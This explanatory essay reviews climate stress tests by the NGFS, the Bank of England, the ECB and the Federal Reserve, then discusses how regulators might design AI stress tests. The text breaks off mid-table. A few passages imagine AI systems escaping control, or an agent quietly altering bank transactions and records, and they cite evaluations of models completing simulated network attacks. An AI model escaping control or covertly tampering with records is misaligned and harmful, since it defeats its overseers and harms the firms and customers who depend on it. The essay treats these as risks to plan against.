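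The macroeconomic model, NiGEM, combines the damage with the energy results. The modellers have to decide how governments use carbon tax revenue. In orderly scenarios, half goes to public investment and half to paying off debt, and in the others it all funds tax cuts. For "Delayed Transition" and "Fragmented World", they also raise the extra return that investors demand by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032, to represent a loss of business confidence. They apply the output losses from gradual warming to each country separately, with no response from trade or monetary policy. This leaves out many second-round effects, which are further losses caused by how institutions and markets react to the first ones.

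From there a bank is largely on its own. In February 2026 the NGFS added a table that matches results from the energy models to standard industry codes, but it reminds users that they remain responsible for their own risk management. A bank commonly estimates its losses on a group of loans as:

Expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount lent

Suppose a bank has lent £100 million to steelmakers, loses 40% of any loan that defaults, and normally expects 2% of these loans to default in a year. Its expected loss is £0.8 million. If the carbon price raises the default rate to 6%, the expected loss is £2.4 million. The bank's analysts have to estimate the 6% themselves, usually from past recessions, none of which involved a carbon price of $300.

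### How a damage function works

The damage function is the link that has attracted the most criticism. The NGFS's versions are complicated, but the economist William Nordhaus used a very simple one in his DICE-2016 model:

D = 0.00236T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, and D is the share of world output lost. At 3°C, the loss is 0.00236 × 9, or about 2.1%. At 6°C, it is 0.00236 × 36, or about 8.5%.

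Many scientists found the second figure hard to believe. The NGFS assumes that average income grows from about $15,000 in 2015 to $65,000 in 2100. A loss of 8.5% would still leave more than $59,000, so people in a world 6°C hotter would be about four times as rich as people were in 2015. Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023) contrast such estimates with insurers' warnings that most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C. Their report, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, from the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, argues that lending and investment would slow to a halt without insurance.

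The problem is extrapolating the formula to higher temperatures. The world has warmed by a little over 1°C so far, and at 1°C the formula gives a loss of 0.24%. If it used T⁴ instead of T², it would give the same loss at 1°C, but 19% instead of 2% at 3°C. We can't tell from experience of mild warming which curve is right. The squared curve also has no threshold at which losses suddenly increase, so going from 5°C to 6°C adds a loss of only 2.6% of output.

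The NGFS instead uses functions that economists estimate from past weather and output. Another difficulty with these is deciding how long the harm lasts. Suppose a hot year takes 1% off a country's output. If the economy recovers fully the following year, a run of 30 hot years leaves output 1% lower than it would have been. If the lost growth never returns, each hot year takes off another 1%, and output ends up 26% lower. Ju and colleagues call the persistence of these effects an unresolved question.

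The choice of damage function has a large effect on the results. Trust and colleagues cite a comparison of two published methods for the same high-warming scenario. One, in which warming affects the level of output, gave a loss of 10% of world output by 2100. The other, in which warming also slows growth, gave 63%. The estimates for 2050 were closer, at 2% and 10%. The NGFS used three damage functions in its first edition, which showed users some of this disagreement, but only one in the second because the results already had so many other sources of uncertainty.

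### The actuaries' warning about false comfort

Trust and colleagues worried most about what the damage functions leave out. The largest omission is tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes, perhaps irreversibly. For example, the Amazon rainforest could be lost or the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse. Crossing one threshold can add to warming and so bring others closer. The functions also leave out sea-level rise and forced mass migration. Researchers cannot capture such events by fitting a curve to recent decades in which they did not happen.

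The actuaries thought that these omissions were already misleading investors. They collected published results from a small number of large UK institutions. One estimated that warming of at least 3°C would reduce its returns by 0.1% a year, and that a transition away from fossil fuels, whether orderly or disorderly, would reduce them by 0.2% a year. Taken literally, those figures imply that the investor would earn more if governments did nothing. The actuaries acknowledged that their sample was not comprehensive. All the institutions had warned that their figures probably understated physical risk, but a board may well remember the figures without the warning.

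Regulators may have made the problem worse. Trust and colleagues argue that shared official scenarios encourage firms to hide behind the NGFS instead of working out what they believe about climate change. They also argue that the effort of doing the calculations leaves firms less time to interpret them.

Their suggested fix was a kind of reverse stress test. An analyst would assume that all economic output disappears at some level of warming, such as 4, 5 or 6°C, and draw an S-shaped curve up to that point. The loss at 3°C is about 30% if output disappears at 6°C, and about 80% if it disappears at 4°C. These curves don't give false comfort, but the gap between 30% and 80% comes entirely from an assumption about the level of warming at which society would collapse, and nobody has data on that.

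The modellers concede many of the omissions. In November 2022, before the actuaries' report appeared, the NGFS and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had already warned that exercises using the scenarios might understate the risks. Ju and colleagues say that their function misses sea-level rise and extremes more severe than any in the historical data. It also ignores future adaptation, such as better flood defences, so not every omission makes the estimate too low. They defend the function as more comprehensive than adding up the effects of separate hazards. In November 2025 the NGFS published a separate note on tipping points, which did not change the loss figures.

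*A tipping point for climate scenarios*, a response from the investment consultancy Mercer, asked whether scenario analysis has no value if it underestimates risk. It probably has some, because a lender can learn that its coastal mortgages are more exposed than its other loans even if every figure is too low. Trust and colleagues themselves accept that the models can help to rank risks. But the lender should not conclude from figures that may be too low that it can afford the total loss.

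### The Kotz paper and its retraction

In 2024 the NGFS adopted a damage function that produced much larger losses. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), had published it in *Nature* that year. PIK also belongs to the consortium that builds the NGFS scenarios.

The previous function considered only changes in average temperature. The new one added temperature variability, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. It also allowed a climate shock to affect output for up to ten years, a compromise between immediate recovery and permanently slower growth. According to the NGFS, this longer-lasting effect accounted for most of the increase in losses.

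Estimated losses from gradual warming rose two- to fourfold. The projected loss of world output in 2050, measured against a hypothetical world with neither climate change nor a transition, went from 2% to 7% under "Net Zero 2050" and from 5% to 15% under "Current Policies". The estimates rose even though the NGFS had also switched to median assumptions about warming and damage. It had previously used more pessimistic ones because it thought the old function was likely to underestimate losses. *New NGFS scenarios*, an analysis by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, placed the new figures in the upper part of the range in the research literature.

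*Nature* then published two critiques, and in August 2025 the NGFS warned users about them. One problem was that the economic data for Uzbekistan contained errors, and the worldwide results were sensitive to whether the analysis included that country. Errors in one country's data can have this effect if they make its output appear to swing wildly. When some of the swings happen to coincide with unusual weather, the statistical method attributes them to the weather.

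The other problem was that the original analysis did not allow for the similarity between neighbouring regions, which often have the same heatwaves and droughts. Data from 100 regions may therefore amount to far fewer than 100 independent observations, so the results may have looked more certain than they were.

The authors broadly agreed with the critics. They released a revised analysis in August 2025 but retracted the paper on 3 December because the changes were "too substantial for a correction", according to the retraction notice quoted by Retraction Watch. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* accepts full responsibility for the error and thanks the four researchers who found the problems. The revised analysis still finds substantial damage by mid-century, greater than the cost of cutting emissions, and the authors planned to submit it for peer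 review.

On the day of the retraction, the NGFS asked users to take it into account and listed the results that did not depend on the paper. These included the effects of climate policy on the economy and the separate estimates for droughts, heat, floods and cyclones. It promised an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. But it did not withdraw the affected figures, and in September 2026 it still offered the full dataset, with a notice listing the affected variables. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of high-end climate scenarios, complained in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the NGFS presumably expected its users to carry on as before.

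Some of the best-known supervisory exercises avoided the problem because they were run early enough to use previous editions of the scenarios. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists six authorities that used the second, third or fourth edition in their stress tests, including the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan. But the Kotz estimates had spread well beyond bank supervision. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke names the US Congressional Budget Office, the OECD, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility among the organisations whose work they reached.

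Users of the fifth edition had no good replacement. They could go back to the fourth, whose damage function the NGFS had described as likely to underestimate losses, use only the results for climate policy, or wait.

The retraction shows the danger of having everyone rely on one figure. If 100 institutions use the same damage function, an error in it affects all of them, and comparing their results will not reveal it. The retraction does not show that the true losses are small, and EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reasonably points out that a dispute over the figure does not remove the threat.

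### What a horizon of a few years changes

The short-term scenarios that the NGFS added in 2025 do not use the Kotz estimates. A damage function driven by average temperature would be of little use over about five years. Some scientists estimate that the world is warming by about 0.3°C a decade, which would add 0.15°C in five years. Under Nordhaus's formula, a rise from 1.4°C to 1.55°C would reduce output by about a further 0.1%, which is too little to matter much to a bank.

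The designer therefore has to specify an event. One of the four short-term scenarios, "Disasters and Policy Stagnation", uses natural disasters. A flood in a particular region can bankrupt particular borrowers within a year, even though the global average temperature has barely changed.

Long scenarios tend to hide such shocks. Suppose a steadily widening gap leaves output 15% below its baseline after 25 years. Annual growth is then only about 0.65 percentage points lower than it would have been. Banks' loss models, mostly fitted to recessions, may barely respond to such a small change. The Bank of England's ordinary stress test, by contrast, assumes a 5% fall in UK output in a single recession.

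A five-year scenario also needs far less guesswork about a bank's future balance sheet than a longer one, and it is better suited to testing trading positions. *ISDA* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason of work by the derivatives industry's trade association, explains that these tests increasingly need near-term shocks that are consistent with market prices.

A short scenario cannot show whether a bank's strategy would work over decades, and a bank cannot treat it as the opening years of a long scenario. The think tank Carbon Tracker notes that the short and long scenarios are only partly comparable because they use different modelling approaches.

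### Loss figures and stated disruptions for AI

An AI version of this chain would fail at the damage function, because no accepted formula links an AI system's abilities to harm. The same system could do great harm or none, depending on who can use it, what access they give it and how well its targets defend themselves. Fitting a curve to past incidents would repeat the problem with T², because those incidents were far smaller than the disasters an exercise would need to cover.

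One substitute is to invent a loss figure. A regulator could assume that an AI-assisted attack has cost every large bank £2 billion. The exercise could then test whether each bank has enough capital to survive, and whether the banks would harm one another by all selling the same assets to recover. The regulator could instead ask how large a loss each bank could bear, which requires no beliefs about AI.

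But the choice of loss figure largely decides the result. A bank that can afford to lose £3 billion passes if the regulator chooses £2 billion and fails if it chooses £4 billion, and we learn nothing about AI from either result. The actuaries' curves have the same weakness. A pass may do more harm than a fail, because it gives the board a precise reason to stop worrying. A loss figure also leaves out nearly everything people would have to do during the crisis. Extra capital does not restart a payment system, and a hospital or government department has no capital ratio to test.

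The alternative is to specify which services fail, for how long, and across how many firms. For example, card payments and online banking might stop for three days at eight of the ten largest banks, with nobody sure whether the latest backups are safe to use. Participants would have to work out how to get wages to people and who can order a supplier's systems to be disconnected. They might also discover that all eight banks planned to call the same small team of specialists.

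The number of firms matters as much as the duration. If one bank's systems fail, many of its customers can use a card from another bank. If eight out of ten banks fail, most customers have no alternative, and the other two banks may not be able to handle the extra demand.

When a scenario states a disruption, participants can still work out a loss figure from their own records. Suppose a payment company would lose £4 million a day for the first two days and £10 million a day after that, as shops moved to its competitors. A three-day failure would cost it £18 million, and a ten-day failure £88 million. The company can check these figures against its contracts, which it could not do with a total that the regulator made up.

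The three days of disruption are also invented, but an engineer who has rebuilt a data centre can judge whether they are realistic, whereas hardly anyone can judge whether a £2 billion loss is. The designer can also run the exercise at one, three and ten days to see when the participants' plans stop working. It therefore seems better for most AI exercises to start from a stated disruption and to use invented losses only for questions about capital or insurance. Financial regulators have already run tests on this basis.

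The exercise takes the disruption as given, so it begins after the safeguards have failed. It cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the attack in time or whether the AI developer could have prevented it. It also gives no indication of how likely the disruption is.

A fixed duration is a particular problem in loss-of-control scenarios, because participants who know that services will return after three days can just wait. In a real crisis, the failure might last until somebody regained control of the AI system, and a clumsy attempt to do so could prolong it. The organisers should therefore keep the end date secret and be willing to move it depending on what participants do.

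Some harms would not look like a failed service. A biological attack could fill hospitals while every computer kept working, so the designer would have to state how many patients there are and how many staff are too ill to work. An AI system might alter a bank's records without interrupting anything. The designer would then specify which records are wrong and for how long, and leave the participants to discover the errors.

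## What the climate exercises found and how far to trust it

Supervisors ran their climate exercises despite the weaknesses in the models, and they mostly reported losses that banks could bear. These results are reassuring if they reflect a modest risk to banks, but several features of the exercises also kept the losses down, so the totals may understate the risk.

### Who does the modelling

In a top-down exercise, the authority calculates every institution's losses, while in a bottom-up exercise each institution calculates its own from a common scenario. Parisi (2022) sets out the trade-offs of the top-down approach in slides on the ECB's climate stress tests. It takes fewer resources, can cover more institutions in finer detail, and produces comparable results because it treats every institution the same way. But it covers a limited range of loans and investments, and it leaves out banks'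 own views and how they might respond.

For example, an authority might apply the same default rate to all steelmakers. A bank may know that one steelmaker it lends to has ordered cleaner furnaces and that another is close to bankruptcy. But the bank may also be too optimistic about customers it has lent to for years.

Parisi lists the Dutch central bank's exercise as top-down and those of the French authorities, the Bank of England and the ECB's bank supervisors as bottom-up. The ECB called its version "constrained" because banks used their own models but had to follow common rules.

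A bottom-up exercise can also have a second round. In the first, firms submit their losses and say how they would respond. The authority looks at the responses together, changes some assumptions and asks again. For example, a firm might have planned to stop lending to an oil company because it assumed another bank would step in. In the second round, the authority can tell the firm to assume that every other bank will stop lending too.

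### The main results

The British exercise began in June 2021. According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), it involved seven banks and building societies, which provide about 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses, and 11 insurers, counting the Lloyd's of London market as one. Banks projected the highest losses in the late-action scenario, where governments wait a decade and then impose a steep carbon price. Their projected loan losses more than doubled in that scenario, adding about £110 billion over 30 years.

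Spread evenly, the losses would be less than £4 billion a year for the seven banks together. But about 40% of them came in the first five years after governments acted, at nearly £9 billion a year. Across firms and scenarios, the losses reduced annual profits by an average of 10 to 15%. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs of moving to net zero emissions without a substantial effect on their capital.

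The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) was larger, with 104 banks. All of them had to describe their methods and report their income from carbon-intensive industries, but only 41 of the more advanced banks projected losses. Those banks expected to lose about €70 billion from three shocks: a sharp rise in carbon prices over three years, severe floods across Europe, and a severe drought and heatwave. They also projected losses over 30 years, which the ECB treated as a guide to the direction of losses and not as a reliable measure of their size.

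The previous year's ordinary stress test produced almost €400 billion of losses at 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. That is about €8 billion per bank, against €1.7 billion in the climate test. The climate figure is lower partly because that test covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures. If the other two-thirds were equally risky, the climate losses would still be only about €5 billion per bank.

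Six of the largest US banks took part in a pilot in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) reports how much the banks expected the probability of default to change, but gives no total loss. For a scenario with a severe hurricane in the north-east and no insurance, they estimated that the average probability would rise by about 0.4 percentage points for commercial property loans (four extra defaults per 1,000 loans) and 0.1 points for home loans (one per 1,000).

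Each bank also chose a second disaster relevant to its own business, such as a hurricane, flood or wildfire in the south-east or south-west. Without insurance, these disasters raised the average probabilities of default by about 2.6 and 1.1 points. The probability of default rose by more than five points for about 9% of the commercial property loans in the affected regions, but changed by half a point or less for most of them.

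| | Bank of England, 2021–22 | ECB, 2022 | Federal Reserve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 banks and 11 insurers | 104 banks, 41 of which projected losses | 6 banks |
| Scenarios | Early action, late action, no additional action | Carbon price shock, floods, drought and heat; three long-term paths | Hurricane, disaster chosen by each bank; two long-term paths |
| Horizon | 30 years | One or three years; 30 years for the long-term paths | One year; ten years for the long-term paths |
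| Balance sheets | Fixed | Fixed, except in the long-term paths | Fixed |
| Main figure | About £110 billion of extra bank losses under late action | About €70 billion from the short-term shocks | Default probabilities up by 0.1 to 2.6 points in the worst disasters |

In 2024, EU authorities tested insurers, pension funds and investment funds as well as banks, using three scenarios for the "Fit for 55" package, the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55% by 2030. The ECB's *Transition risk losses alone unlikely to threaten EU financial stability* (2024) states their conclusion in its title. However, the authorities added that losses could rise, and disruption might follow, if the transition coincided with wider economic shocks.

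### No recession at the same time

Losses were probably low mainly because most of the scenarios don't include an economic crisis. In the ECB's three-year carbon price shock, the EU economy still grows by about 7.4%, compared with 10.5% without the shock. Mining shrinks by about 30% relative to its normal path, but most other borrowers still sell to customers whose incomes are growing.

The ECB compared this scenario with its own analysis of Russia's war in Ukraine. Gas prices rose by almost the same amount in both, and oil prices rose more in the climate scenario. Yet the economy grew in the climate scenario, while the war analysis projected a protracted downturn because it also assumed persistent uncertainty and a loss of confidence. Much of the result therefore depended on the designers' assumptions about things other than energy prices.

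The American banks noticed the same problem, and most told the Federal Reserve that its two long-term scenarios described an orderly future rather than a stressful one. The scenarios also started at the end of 2022, when borrowers were in good financial health and most property loans were small compared with the value of the property.

A borrower that could survive either of two shocks alone may default if both hit at once. Suppose a haulage company earns £10 million a year before interest and owes £4 million a year in interest. A carbon price costs it £4 million a year, and a recession costs it £5 million. The company can pay its interest after either shock, but after both it has only £1 million left and defaults.

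If the authority adds a recession to the climate scenario, it should also run the recession by itself, because a severe enough recession will cause large losses whatever happens to the climate. It should attribute only the extra losses in the combined scenario to climate change. In the haulage example, neither a climate test alone nor a recession test alone would show the default.

### Fixed balance sheets

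The British and American exercises assumed that banks would keep the same loans throughout, which is an obvious weakness over 30 years. The Bank of England thought this assumption had probably raised the losses on balance, because real banks would have decades to reduce their lending to vulnerable companies. The assumption therefore does not explain why the losses were low.

It can also push losses down. Suppose a bank has 1,000 credit card customers, 100 of whom have shaky finances, and 60 of those default in the first decade. If no new customers replace them, only 40 shaky customers remain and later losses fall. A real bank would keep taking on new customers, some of whom would also default. The Bank of England found this effect particularly strong in consumer lending.

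The ECB let balance sheets change in its 30-year scenarios, and banks chose to lend less to polluting industries. In the "hot house world", where governments adopt no new climate policies, banks' planned lending to electricity and energy companies was about half what it was in an orderly transition. This reduced the banks' projected losses, but power companies would then need another source of money. If an exercise only adds up banks' losses, lending less will look like a success even if it causes a shortage of power stations.

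### Losses that land on someone else

The British scenarios did not explicitly include an important second-round effect, the economic damage caused when banks and insurers withdraw from places at risk of flooding, even though the firms' answers showed that they would withdraw.

Under "No Additional Action", general insurers planned to raise premiums as flooding got worse. Their answers implied that about 7% of the UK households they covered might have to go without insurance. Banks planned to make fewer new loans against homes at risk of flooding. A family could therefore lose its insurance, be refused a mortgage by other banks, and have to sell when its neighbours were selling too. Falling house prices would then increase the bank's loss on any borrower who defaulted. Nearly half of the banks' projected mortgage losses in this scenario came from a tenth of postcode districts, so the effect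 on some towns could be severe even if the national average was not.

Life insurers' results looked manageable partly because losses fell on their policyholders. The insurers' investments lost about £200 billion, or 15% of their value, under "No Additional Action". The insurers passed about 90% of this loss to policyholders, including people saving for a pension, or absorbed it elsewhere on their balance sheets, so their shareholders were fairly safe.

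The ECB's trading figures have a similar gap. Banks reported that their hedges, contracts that pay out when prices move against them, more than made up for their losses on shares. But those payments have to come from another party, and if that party is a bank or fund with its own climate losses, it might be unable to pay when the hedge is most needed.

The second round of the British exercise, in February 2022, showed some of these problems. The Bank of England told firms to assume that their competitors were taking similar action and, separately, that their losses were twice what they had projected. Banks then recognised that withdrawing credit might bankrupt smaller borrowers if no other lender was available. They also expected green investments to be less profitable if everyone rushed into them. When firms assumed double the losses, they mostly planned to do the same things faster.

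Counting these effects would probably raise the estimated losses, though the exercises don't show by how much. The second round established that the plans conflicted, but it did not produce a new total that accounted for the conflict.

### Models that barely responded

Banks often estimated climate losses with models they had built for recessions. In the ECB's long-term scenarios, default rates hardly differed between an orderly and a disorderly transition, except in mining, even though the scenarios affected industries very differently. About 10% of the 41 banks that made projections ignored climate factors and relied on ordinary economic variables, and others used little besides the carbon price.

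The banks' models also produced different results for the same borrowers. The Bank of England found that when a company had borrowed from more than one bank, the highest estimated loss rate was on average about ten times the lowest. Some of this gap was reasonable, because the banks had made different types of loan and took different views of the companies' plans to cut emissions. But a tenfold gap is too large to put much weight on a single bank's figure. In the Federal Reserve's exercise, the banks' estimates of the effect on default probability differed by over one percentage point for more than a fifth of loans to shared borrowers, and by over five points for almost 6%.

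The weaker methods generally seem to have produced lower losses, so their errors would cancel out less in the total than random errors would. General insurers that could adapt commercial models to the British scenarios typically projected much higher losses than those that could not. The Bank's staff calculated that the increase in UK insurance losses could be up to four times what firms had submitted. They also put life insurers' investment losses about 50% higher than submitted in two of the three scenarios, and banks' corporate loan losses under "No Additional Action" about 40% higher.

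Most of the ECB's banks left out insurance and government disaster relief when they estimated losses from drought and heat, which probably made those estimates too high. Still, the ECB judged that its overall figure of €70 billion "significantly understates the actual risk". It cited the lack of a recession and the crude models, and added that much of the banks' business was outside the test and that supervisors had not adjusted the banks' estimates, as they would in an ordinary test.

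### Whether the risk to banks is modest

The losses may also have been low because the risk to banks really is modest. A bank usually fails because it loses a lot of money quickly, or because its depositors fear that it will. Climate policy and warming mostly develop over decades, whereas many business loans last only a few years. A bank that lends to a coal mine for five years needs to know whether the mine can repay it in that time, not whether the mine will still be open in 2050.

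The British results offer some support for this view. The industries most affected by the transition accounted for about a third of banks' corporate loan losses but only about 14% of their corporate lending. That is a serious problem for those industries but a limited one for a bank with varied customers.

An ECB figure that seems to conflict with this is a poor guide to how much a bank could lose. On average, more than 60% of the interest that the ECB's banks earned from non-financial companies came from 22 carbon-intensive industries. But those industries include construction, shops and property, and make up about 54% of the EU economy. A bank that lends to shops does not face the same danger as one that lends to oil refineries.

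It seems plausible, then, that a gradual transition would not cause a banking crisis by itself. The "Fit for 55" exercise reached the same conclusion. But the low loss totals are weak evidence for it, because a model that barely responds to climate change will produce low losses whether the risk is small or large. A supervisor could check for this by giving banks a much harsher scenario. If a bank's losses hardly rise, its model probably isn't measuring the risk.

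The case is weaker for physical damage. American banks found that the choice between a moderate and a high emissions pathway mattered less than how rare a storm they assumed, because the pathways differ little before 2050. The British and European authorities moved some later damage forward into their 30-year scenarios, which helped, but banks were especially unsure of the results. A modest risk to banks also does not imply a modest risk to anyone else, because banks can protect themselves by leaving a flooded town, while the people who live there may not be able to leave.

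### The supervisors' defence

Supervisors would answer that these exercises shouldn't be judged by their totals, because the aim was to learn. The ECB called its test a joint learning exercise for banks and supervisors. The Bank of England let firms choose different methods so that they would develop their own skills, and accepted that this made the results less consistent.

The exercises exposed many gaps in firms' data. British banks often did not know where their customers' factories were, so they could not tell whether a flood would hit them. They also struggled to assign large customers to the right industry. In the ECB's test, 65% of banks had to estimate at least some energy ratings for the buildings that secured their loans, and different banks reported different emissions for the same companies. American banks lacked consistent records of insurance cover and basic facts about buildings,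 such as the number of floors.

The Bank also gave the British insurers seven hypothetical lawsuits, such as a claim that a company had misled customers about how green its products were, and asked which insurance policies would pay out if the claims succeeded. Several insurers struggled to work out which of their policies contained the relevant wording. They could fix that problem whether or not such lawsuits were likely.

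It is harder to show that the exercises made firms better at managing the risk. In November 2021, the ECB reported that about a quarter of banks had tried a climate stress test or something similar. In the 2022 exercise, about 40% said they had a framework for such tests at the end of 2021. The ECB suggested that preparing for its test may have encouraged some of them to develop one, but it had asked different questions the first time and warned that the comparison was only indicative. Even among the banks with a framework, about 40% did not consider the test results when they carried out their business strategy.

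The defence is convincing on the data gaps but less so on strategy, because firms gave much the same answers whatever the scenario. British firms mostly followed their existing net zero plans, even in a scenario where governments had given up on climate policy. The Bank found that participants struggled to think through their responses in depth, partly because they had to guess what form climate policy would take.

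### Which findings would carry over to AI

The climate findings most useful for AI exercises are those that recurred under different designs. The clearest example is missing data: all three exercises found that banks lacked basic facts about their customers, despite using different scenarios, horizons and methods. An AI exercise would probably reveal similar gaps, such as a bank not knowing which AI models its suppliers use or what those models have permission to do. The organisers could ask for this information before the exercise starts. A hospital that needs three weeks to list the AI agents with access to its patient records would learn something important without anyone having to estimate the chance of a disaster.

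The exercises also repeatedly revealed shared dependencies. Many British banks relied on a small number of outside companies for their climate models, and most of the American banks also used outside suppliers. Those suppliers kept their methods secret, so the American banks had trouble checking whether the models worked. Banks also depended on insurers to pay for flood damage, while insurers were planning to raise prices or leave the market. Firms that use the same few AI developers and cloud providers would have a similar problem. A bank might plan to replace a compromised AI system with another vendor's product without knowing that both run on the same model.

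The third finding useful for AI exercises is that plans that are sensible on their own can fail when everyone carries them out at once. Only the British exercise tested this directly, so the evidence is thinner, but the logic applies to any shared resource. Suppose three hospitals each plan to send their emergency patients to the other two if an AI-assisted attack locks their records. Each plan works if only one hospital is hit. In a second round, the organisers could tell each hospital that the other two are full and ask what it would do next. This takes little effort to arrange and doesn't require a model of how AI systems behave.

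The total losses depended much more on the design of the exercise, including whether a recession happened at the same time, how many years and loans the test covered, and which losses counted as the bank's own. The design could even change how the scenarios ranked. British and European banks projected lower losses from early climate action than from late action, but both exercises used NGFS scenarios that already assumed delay would be more disruptive. The American banks projected more defaults under "Net Zero 2050" than under "Current Policies". Their test covered only ten years and assessed physical damage separately, so it counted the costs of cutting emissions but not the benefits.

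An AI exercise would have even less basis for a total, since its organisers would also have to invent the size of the shock. If they need a figure, they should publish a range, with and without a simultaneous recession or other crisis. They could also ask several firms to estimate the damage if the same supplier failed. If the answers differed tenfold, as British banks' estimates did for borrowers they shared, the organisers should not add them up.

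In the American pilot, the disasters that banks chose for themselves did more damage than the hurricane that the Federal Reserve chose for everyone. A regulator could also set a common AI scenario, so that it can compare firms, and then ask each firm to add the failure that would hurt it most. A payments company might choose an agent that quietly alters transactions, and a hospital might choose the loss of its records.

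## How financial regulators test disruption, and now AI

The climate exercises mostly measured how much money firms would lose. Financial regulators also run tests in which they assume a system has failed and ask firms how they would restore the service. The Bank of England ran two of these, in 2022 and 2024, and is now adapting the method to AI.

### Tests that start from a failure

The standard in an operational stress test is an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to a vital service that an authority or firm will accept. For example, a tolerance for payments could be that they arrive by the end of the day they are due. A bank that needed two days to restore payments would exceed that tolerance, however much capital it had.

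The 2022 test involved providers and users of a British retail payments scheme, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. They modelled a disruption that damaged the integrity of data, which can be harder to deal with than an outage. When a payment system comes back from an outage with its records intact, firms can work through the queue. But if some records show the wrong amount or recipient, firms have to find the errors before restarting to avoid making incorrect payments, and that may take them past the deadline.

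One lesson was that firms should plan to limit the harm from missed payments as well as look for another way to deliver them. A bank that cannot process a customer's wages could lend her the money until they arrive, so she can still pay her rent. The test also led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, to revise the standard firms were tested against, the impact tolerance for payments it had set in 2021.

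The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial institutions provide to one another. Participants supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond. The most useful finding for AI is that firms can cause further disruption when they cut their links to a hacked bank to protect themselves. If a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade, cuts off a large bank, that bank's trades may not go through and other firms may not get their money. The Bank of England concluded that firms needed to understand disconnection better so that they could keep links to payment systems and clearing houses open where the risk allowed. Disconnecting an AI system that had escaped control could cause the same problem.

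The Bank has since renamed these exercises CORSTs. Despite the name, they are closer to exploratory scenarios than to ordinary stress tests. The Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation, and participation is voluntary.

### How an outage becomes a financial crisis

A payment system can fail for a day without causing a crisis. Participants in the 2024 test tried to work out when such a failure would cause one by looking at three transmission channels: operational, financial and confidence.

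The operational channel is the effect on other firms that need the service to do their own work. A pension fund expects £200 million through the bank that morning and has to pay £180 million for bonds in the afternoon. The money does not arrive, so the fund cannot pay, and the seller cannot complete a purchase of its own.

The financial channel is the effect on firms' cash and the value of what they own. The pension fund is solvent, but it now has to borrow £180 million or sell assets by the afternoon. If dozens of funds do the same, borrowing becomes expensive and asset prices fall, which also affects investors who have never dealt with the bank.

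Then people start to wonder whether the bank can't pay because its computers are down or because it has run out of money, since the two look much alike from outside. This is the confidence channel, and it can also affect banks whose systems are working normally if their customers decide not to take the chance.

Each channel needs a different remedy. Engineers can restore the payment system, but the pension fund needs a £180 million loan, and neither remedy can stop a rumour. A bank that plans only for its own recovery time will miss the other two channels. Timing also matters, since a failure late on a busy afternoon may do more harm than a longer one over a weekend. The Bank of England published a method with its 2024 findings to help firms work through these steps themselves.

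### Parliament asks for an AI test

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". It accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April, but agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, particularly because the future of AI is so uncertain.

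Breeden said Bank staff were using scenarios to explore what AI investment and adoption might do to the economy and financial markets. They were also working with partners abroad on simulations of AI trading agents, to see when the agents would all behave alike, and adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies.

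In April, the FPC saw little sign that firms' use of advanced AI endangered the financial system, but it thought the risk could grow quickly. By July, its main worry was attacks from outside. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* that month cited tests by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates AI models. The latest models had completed two simulated attacks on small company networks that no earlier model had finished. In another challenge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to do a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. Nobody was defending the networks, so the tests do not show that a model could break into a well-run bank. The Bank still warned firms not to assume that such limits would last.

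Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In October, G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks against banks. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the planned scenarios look much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have been modelling for years. The Financial Stability Board has produced guidance rather than an exercise, listing 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, including testing and incident management.

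The Bank's own plans became more definite in November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational test. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities would practise coordinating their response to several AI incidents at once. It had announced no outcome by the start of that month.

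The Treasury Committee has therefore got part of what it wanted. It asked for tests of market shocks, but the test planned for 2027 covers cyber incidents and service outages. A market test may follow. The Bank also runs system-wide exploratory scenarios, which trace one shock through banks, insurers, investment funds and others to see how their reactions affect one another. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is among the options for the next one, but that the Bank has not decided.

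### Four events that people call AI risk

"AI stress test" can refer to at least four different events, and a firm could be well prepared for one and helpless in another.

| Event | How it starts | Misuse or loss of control? | British exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI share prices | Investors expect lower profits from AI | Neither | Private-markets scenario, in part |
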